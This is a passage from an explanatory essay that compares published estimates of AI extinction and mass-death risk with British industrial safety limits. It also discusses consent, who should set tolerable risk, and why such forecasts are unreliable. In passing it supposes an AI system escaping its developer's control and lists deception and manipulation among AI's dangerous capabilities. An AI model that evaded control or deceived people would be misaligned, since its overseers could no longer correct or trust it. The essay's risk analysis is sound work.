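The delay question, as Noetel describes it, gives the reduction in risk but not what people would lose by waiting. If a successful AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would mean 620 million more deaths, or 7.6% of the people now alive, to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk. Counting only people alive today, and assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if AI would prevent less than about 60% of deaths. For a 50-year delay, the figure is about 12%.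 Respondents might still have chosen to wait if they had seen these numbers, but the share might have been lower than 80%.

The answer options also affect poll results. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), respondents preferred a "balanced" option, but 69% chose strict rules once the pollsters removed it. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports that the poll covered 2,010 adults in January 2026. Supporters and opponents of strict rules could each accurately quote part of this result. In SARA, which also used a forced choice, 74% of Australians worried more about too little AI regulation than too much.

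Other recent surveys tend to ask for a forecast or about smaller harms. Roy Morgan (2025) polled 1,413 Australians in October 2025, and one in four said AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades. This doesn't measure how much risk they would tolerate, since a person can think extinction very unlikely and still refuse any avoidable risk of it. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) did ask about acceptance, but for AI that helps with legal disputes, and respondents rated the risks as only medium in severity.

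People may also find it hard to engage with the subject of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The test measured what might mobilise people, so it does not show that they would accept a higher risk of extinction than of unemployment.

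### Consent to a risk that nobody can avoid

People who live near a chemical works can object at a planning inquiry, lobby their representatives or move away, and the company may offer them jobs or pay for local amenities. This is weak consent at best, and ministers kept the Canvey Island plants open despite residents' objections. But the residents had some influence and received some of the benefits.

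A farmer who has never used AI has neither, but would die along with the developers in an extinction-scale event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a similar mismatch for AI risks in general. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility to developers and governance bodies.

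Using AI isn't consent to this risk either. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice voluntarily accepts the risk of a bad answer, but avoiding chatbots would not protect them from a system that escaped its developer's control. So even if Starr's factor of 1,000 were right, it would not justify a looser limit for extinction.

Compensating people for the risk is hardly more promising. Growiec and Prettner calculated that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. That figure is probably too high because their model makes an extreme assumption about present living standards. But fair compensation for imposing such a risk would still be enormous, and a developer would have to pay it in advance.

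Requiring everyone's consent would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people a veto, and no government could approve a power station under that rule. Democracies instead let elected governments accept some risks for everyone, within limits such as those HSE sets on individual risk. This works less well for a global risk, because a government would be accepting it for people who did not elect it. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, so roughly 96% of the deaths in an extinction-scale event would occur outside the country.

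The even split over a 1% risk shows why a vote is also an uncomfortable way to decide. People can choose for themselves whether to ski, but everyone shares a risk of extinction, so any decision would override half the people. Refusing the risk would also harm some people, such as patients with a fatal disease that AI might have cured. Whether the two groups have equal claims depends on whether imposing a new danger is worse than failing to remove an old one. British practice suggests that it is, since HSE limits imposed risks even when the benefits are large.

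### Governments, companies and technologists

Koessler and colleagues would leave elected bodies and regulators to decide how much risk is tolerable. The usual objection is that governments know too little about AI and move too slowly. Governments can hire experts to estimate the risk without letting them decide what is tolerable. Slowness is still a problem, and the American state laws passed so far set no maximum probability of catastrophe. Governments can also have a stake in the decision if they want the economic or military advantages of AI, and no single government represents everyone at risk.

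Campos and colleagues would let companies set their own risk tolerance until governments do. A company that releases a model imposes some risk whether or not it publishes a limit, and outsiders can at least criticise a published limit. But the company collects the revenue while other people bear most of the risk, and only 23% of Australians in the SARA survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. An interim limit can also remain in use, as the Canvey benchmark did. Approval by an independent body would reduce the conflict of interest, though someone would have to give that body authority.

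Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think technologists should not decide what risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They cite Starr's later view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. Starr thought it was a sign of an autocratic society when experts had the power to decide what is acceptable.

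They also accuse technologists of weakening established limits, especially for military AI. In conventional safety engineering, society decides how much risk to tolerate, and analysts turn that into a numerical threshold. The builder then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets the threshold in a particular setting. Under one widely used scale, a protective system at the top level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

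Google DeepMind's framework derived a target from a safety case, which lets the developer use its own argument to set the standard it has to meet. Khlaaf and West also object when a company gives assurances that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or giving a probability. They think fear of losing an arms race with China has become an excuse for using AI in defence before anyone has shown that it meets military safety standards.

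Their account makes the older limits sound more democratic than they were. The drafters of the airliner standard and HSE's officials chose most of the figures themselves. In 1969, Starr inferred the public's tolerance without asking the public. He later proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 per person per year for nuclear power, the same figure HSE adopted for the public. But the objection to companies setting their own limits still holds, because regulators answered to elected governments and did not sell reactors or airliners.

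Established methods may also fit general-purpose AI poorly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk were written before such systems existed, when each AI product had a narrow purpose. Khlaaf and West respond to this kind of argument by insisting that evaluators judge each use separately, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. This approach is sensible for a model that helps to select military targets, but it is much harder to apply to a downloadable model that a stranger might use to make a pathogen, because the developer never specified that use and may never learn of it.

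The criticism that limits have been weakened applies more to companies that measure risk against their competitors than to people worried about extinction in general. Russell's proposed limit, for example, is stricter than HSE's limits for individuals. A company that chooses its own limit and then releases a model under it also makes the decision for everyone, whereas governments can ignore a limit that a researcher proposes.

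## Comparing estimates of AI risk with the criteria

The main recent estimates of the risk of extinction or mass death from AI are tens of millions of times above the British societal line, if that line is extended to such death tolls. They are also at least 40 times the limit of one in a million per year for each person. But these estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and no existing method could show that an advanced AI system met limits this strict.

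### From a probability to a yearly rate

An estimate such as "10% within a decade" has to become a yearly figure before anyone can compare it with a yearly limit. If the probability over T years is p, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. With p = 0.1 and T = 10, the rate is 1.05% per year, about 10,000 times one in a million and 100 times the British limit for the public. It amounts to 86 million expected deaths per year, more than the 62 million people who now die each year from all causes. Since Hubinger said "over" 10%, these numbers are minimums.

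The yearly risk depends on the deadline as well as the percentage. Shendruk also describes the same estimate as a chance of extinction by 2030, apparently by mistake, and that deadline would more than double the yearly rate, to 2.4%. Many well-known estimates have no deadline. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A 25% chance is 2.8% per year if it covers ten years, and 0.4% if it covers 75. Some people also use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so it is often unclear how many deaths an estimate refers to. Hinton said that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

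### Forecasts of extinction and mass death

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in areas such as geopolitics) spent months trying to persuade each other. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

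Averaged over 78 years, these are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 per year. The superforecasters' figure is 49 times one in a million but half the British limit for the public, so on individual risk alone it would fall in the tolerable band, subject to the ALARP test. Estimates also varied widely within the groups. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters again in May and June 2026 and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). One question was about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The answers can be plotted directly on an F-N graph because they give a frequency for N or more deaths, with N at about 820 million.

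The forecasters considered two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the chances rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. With rapid progress, the yearly rate is about 0.2% both to 2030 and to 2050, so in that scenario these experts expected the danger to begin before 2030.

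### Catastrophes counted in deaths or dollars

Other estimates cannot go on the graph because they define a catastrophe by either deaths or financial damage. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

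The experts' figure is about 3.9% per year, nearly 200 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents with 50 or more deaths. The comparison is misleading because the forecast includes events that kill nobody, such as a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, and because HSE's limit is for one site. According to HSE's 1992 figure, the world had about 0.25 chemical accidents per year with 100 or more deaths, six times the rate the experts expect for a smaller AI event. A few dozen deaths at that expected rate would not make AI an unusually dangerous industry, but the forecast for hundreds of millions of deaths would.

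*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and showed participants one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

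Assuming companies and governments take no further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, equivalent to at least 2.1% per year. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

If every catastrophe meant a million deaths, 2.1% per year would be two million times the British line, which is 1 in 100 million at that size. But an event could also qualify as a catastrophe through financial losses, and that threshold is much easier to reach. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes a panellist who noted that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the total would exceed $1 million, the threshold for "substantial" harm. By the same arithmetic, two million people losing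 a year's pay would be a $100 billion catastrophe with no deaths.

This survey's definition of catastrophe probably explains much of the gap between its estimates and others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that forecasting tournaments that counted only catastrophes with 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that risks of 10% would be treated as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Whether AI risk would also be intolerable under the British line depends on how many of the imagined catastrophes would kill people. If one in 100 killed a million people, the rate of such catastrophes would be about 20,000 times what the line permits for a single site. The limit would rise to 0.19%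 per year if AI received the combined allowance of the roughly 190,000 major-hazard sites that the world would have at Britain's density. AI would then exceed the limit only if more than about one in 11 of the catastrophes killed a million people.

Adding up the 18 risks would not help either, and the researchers warned against combining them because the categories overlap. An AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, but the overlap means they are not independent.

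The table shows the main estimates as yearly rates and the ratio of each rate to the British upper line, 0.01/N, extended to the estimate's death toll, N.

| Estimate | Outcome | Original figure | Yearly rate | Multiple of the British line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1.05% | Over 8.6 billion |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 320 million |
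| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 40 million |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 5% by 2050 | 0.21% | 170 million |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 1% by 2050 | 0.041% | 34 million |
| AI experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% | Mixed units |
| 272 experts, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 21.5% in five years | 4.7% | Mixed units |

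Even with the combined allowance of 190,000 sites, the lowest multiple in the table would be about 180. For deaths on this scale, the result does not depend on whether AI counts as one site or as a worldwide industry.

### The claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying

Noetel makes a similar comparison, claiming that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial flying. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) traces the claim to the technical report of the SARA survey. Noetel's article does not show the calculation, but he puts deaths from flying at about 150 a year, which implies 600,000 a year for AI. His image of five Dreamliners crashing every day gives the same total if each carries about 330 people.

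Two forecasts from the 2022 tournament would produce that number. Take a 2% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, or 0.8 billion, and the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction, which would kill 8 billion:

2% × 0.8 billion + 0.38% × 8 billion = 46 million expected deaths

46 million / 75 years / 150 ≈ 4,100

Replacing the 2% and 0.38% with the AI experts' figures of 12% and 3% gives about 30,000, Noetel's other multiple. Since this method reproduces both of his numbers, it is probably close to the one he used. The method counts extinction twice, because extinction also kills more than 10% of people, but correcting this only lowers the first result to about 3,900.

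The figure for flying is less certain. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports 394 deaths on board in 2025 and 244 in 2024. Dividing by 394 instead of 150 reduces the multiple from 4,100 to about 1,600.

Changing the unit makes a bigger difference. Spread over the world's population, 600,000 expected deaths per year is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 for each person. Noetel's figure of 1 in 30 million is the risk of a single flight, so a year of AI risk equals the risk of about 2,300 flights. That makes AI about 1,100 times riskier than flying for someone who takes two flights a year, but 23 times riskier for someone who takes 100. If a billion people each use AI once a day, one use is about 50 times as risky as one flight.

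A yearly risk of 1 in 13,000 is also slightly below the British limit for the public. The same forecast can therefore be used to accurately describe AI as thousands of times riskier than flying or as barely tolerable.

Flying and AI do not overlap on an F-N graph. Fatal air crashes happen several times a year and kill at most a few hundred people each, whereas the AI forecast covers only events that kill at least 800 million. Nobody expects AI to kill 600,000 people in a typical year. If the forecasts are anywhere near correct, AI does have far more expected deaths than flying, but "4,000 times" is much too precise.

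### Counted frequencies and degrees of belief

The fatal accident rate for flying is based on a very large number of flights. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. At nearly 40 million flights a year, that is about 35 fatal accidents in five years, enough to estimate the underlying rate to within about a third. Death counts vary because compilers differ on what to include. IATA counted 394 deaths in 2025, while Learmount (2026), in *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, counted 420, a 7% difference that hardly matters.

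Engineers can estimate how often a chemical plant will have a major accident even if it has never had one. They calculate the frequency from how often tanks have burst and valves have stuck at many plants over many years. The estimate may be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but each input is based on events that have happened.

Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, each with its own failure rate, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can't easily divide a neural network in this way. Its behaviour also changes with retraining and new releases, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing advanced AI to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

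An estimated 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a forecaster is given what they know. Two careful forecasters can reach very different estimates without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Small accidents may not help much either. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an AI system's state is stable until some quantity, such as the computing power behind it, crosses a critical level. Losses are zero below that level and can be enormous above it. If AI behaved like this, a long record without accidents would reveal little about how close the critical level was. The model is theoretical, and nobody has identified such a quantity in a real system, but it shows why the airliner drafters' method of starting from the accident record may not work for AI.

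Converting to a yearly rate adds another distortion if most of the danger comes from one event, such as the first time somebody builds a superintelligent AI. A 10% risk from that event would be close to zero in most years and 10% in one, rather than 1% in each of ten years. It may then be fairer to compare the risk with the limit for a longer period. A limit of one in a million per year adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over a century. A 10% risk is 1,000 times that, whereas 1% per year is 10,000 times the yearly limit.

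### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The philosopher Toby Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very small risk estimate can be less informative than it looks, because the argument behind it might be flawed. The total risk has two parts:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

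Suppose a safety argument concludes that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10^9. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is, then the total is

0.999 × 10^−9 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

This is 10,000 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the argument to lower its estimate to 1 in 10^12 would barely change the total.

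The *Reactor Safety Study* had a gap of this kind, because its team could not quantify failures that disable several safety systems at once.

A critic can object that the 1% is a guess. For a physics experiment that resembles natural events, the risk might be only one in a million even if the argument is flawed, which would make the total 2 in a billion. Independent arguments also lower the total. At Brookhaven, physicists had both a theoretical argument and the evidence of the Moon's survival. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk were 1% only if both were flawed, the total would fall to about 1 in 90 million.

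For AI, this argument matters most to anyone who claims that a system meets a strict limit. If the risk is 1% when a safety argument is flawed, a developer can show that the total risk is below 1 in a million only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 10,000. To meet the British line extended to extinction, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 8 billion, and no argument about a complex system is that reliable.

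Correcting for the chance that an analysis is wrong can undermine a claim of extreme safety, but it has much less effect on large risk estimates. For example, if an analysis puts the risk at 1% and has a 10% chance of being wrong, the total risk is 0.9% if the true risk is zero when the analysis is wrong, and 1.9% if it is 10%.

### Critics who reject extinction probabilities

Some critics oppose using these probabilities in policy. In their essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past events, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but no comparable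 theory exists for technology and government. The third is to rely on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesswork.

They also don't think a good track record makes up for this. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports one below 1%. Under the usual scoring rules, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts or more to show reliably that she was worse than a forecaster who reported the true values. A forecaster who reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1% can therefore have an excellent record. One common rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose higher numbers.

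People who worry about AI may be more likely to study the risk or enter tournaments. The 272-expert study acknowledges that its volunteers may be unusually worried. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of over 4,000 people that suggests researchers are generally not very concerned.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection is that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials want to ban the release of downloadable models, they have to justify the ban to the people who lose by it with more than a forecaster's intuition.

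The usual reply is that a government that allows a model's release accepts whatever risk the model poses, even if it refuses to use a number, and that its decision often implies a number anyway. In the earlier example, a one-year delay would remove the whole extinction risk but lead to 62 million deaths. A government that rejected the delay purely to save the most lives now would be acting as if the risk were below 0.76%.

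In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he does not know how much to worry, but thinks the stakes are high enough that many people should study the question. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That calculation does not require knowing the total risk, although the size of the reduction would be a guess.

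The reply shows that governments can't avoid the judgement, but it doesn't make the forecasts more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing on that point, and their criticism is strongest against treating 3% like a plant's calculated accident frequency. It doesn't support the conclusion that the risk is below one in a million, because that claim would need the same missing data or theory.

### Risk models for AI

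Some researchers have tried to replace a single guess with a structured analysis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from initial hazard to harm for six risks: biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, and geopolitical conflict. People can then debate each step separately. For example, a biologist can judge how hard it is to grow a pathogen without having an opinion about superintelligence.

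The method of Wisakanto and colleagues goes further and produces an estimate. Assessors work through a long list covering an AI system's capabilities, specialised knowledge, access to tools and the outside world, and the parts of society it might harm. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. They look separately for harm from the system doing a task too well, such as manipulating people, and from it doing a task badly.

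For each danger, the assessors trace a path from the system to the harm, choose one band for the harm's likelihood and another for its severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. The bands are about an order of magnitude wide because the data do not support point values. A workbook combines the results into a report card, which a regulator or developer can compare with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

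The team chose breadth over depth because they thought addressing the right question was more useful than being precise. Their main result is the method and the workbook, not an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The likelihoods in the workbook are still judgements, but other people can see where each came from and dispute it.

The earlier calculation for biological attacks multiplied three uncertain judgements, so the result carries the uncertainty of all three. If each is known only to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction. If all three are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27.

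The lowest risk estimate that a model of AI risk can credibly give depends on how likely the model is to have left something out. If it had a one in ten chance of missing an important path to disaster, and the risk in that case were 1%, then any total below 1 in 1,000 would be too low. A longer list of hazards can reduce the chance of an omission. But a report card that showed a risk of one in a million would mostly reflect which hazards its assessors had thought of.

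### Using a limit that nobody can verify

Nobody can establish by observation that an AI system meets a limit of one in a million per year. If an activity has run for n years without an accident, its yearly risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a risk above one in a million would therefore take about three million years of operation without an accident. With forty models in use at once, it would still take about 75,000 years, and most of the models would be obsolete within two or three years.

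Laboratory tests have a related limitation. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that evaluations can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but when they don't, the testers may just not have tried hard enough. Tests can therefore show that a model exceeds a limit much more easily than they can show that it meets one.

A rough comparison is still useful where the gap between the estimates and a criterion is wider than the disagreement among the estimates. Even the lowest estimate in the table is 34 million times the British line for one site. The comparison with the one-in-a-million limit is less certain, because the superforecasters' median is only 49 times that limit and a quarter of superforecasters gave extinction probabilities close to zero. Someone who trusted that quarter could reasonably conclude that the risk meets the limit.

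Ranking scenarios by risk is easier than estimating the risk of each, at least when the same people judge both. An expert who exaggerates every AI risk tenfold still gives the right ratio between slow and rapid progress, so the fivefold difference the Forecasting Research Institute found between them may be more reliable than either forecast. Close rankings mean little, however, when the uncertainty ranges almost coincide, as they do for the 272 experts' estimates of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Rankings also depend on the question, since these experts placed overreliance on AI eighth among the risks that most worried them but twentieth by severity.

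When estimates are this uncertain, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. In Britain, the operator of a plant has to show that its risk is tolerable. If AI developers had the same duty, the lack of a reliable estimate would count against releasing a model. It would count in favour of release if a government first had to show that the risk was too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests.

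Developers have no way to prove that a risk is below one in a million, so requiring them to do so would amount to a ban. A regulator could avoid a ban by setting limits on earlier steps instead, as the planners of Mars missions did for their containers. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, which is feasible. But the tests would have to resemble real attacks, and attackers can keep looking for a method that the testers missed.
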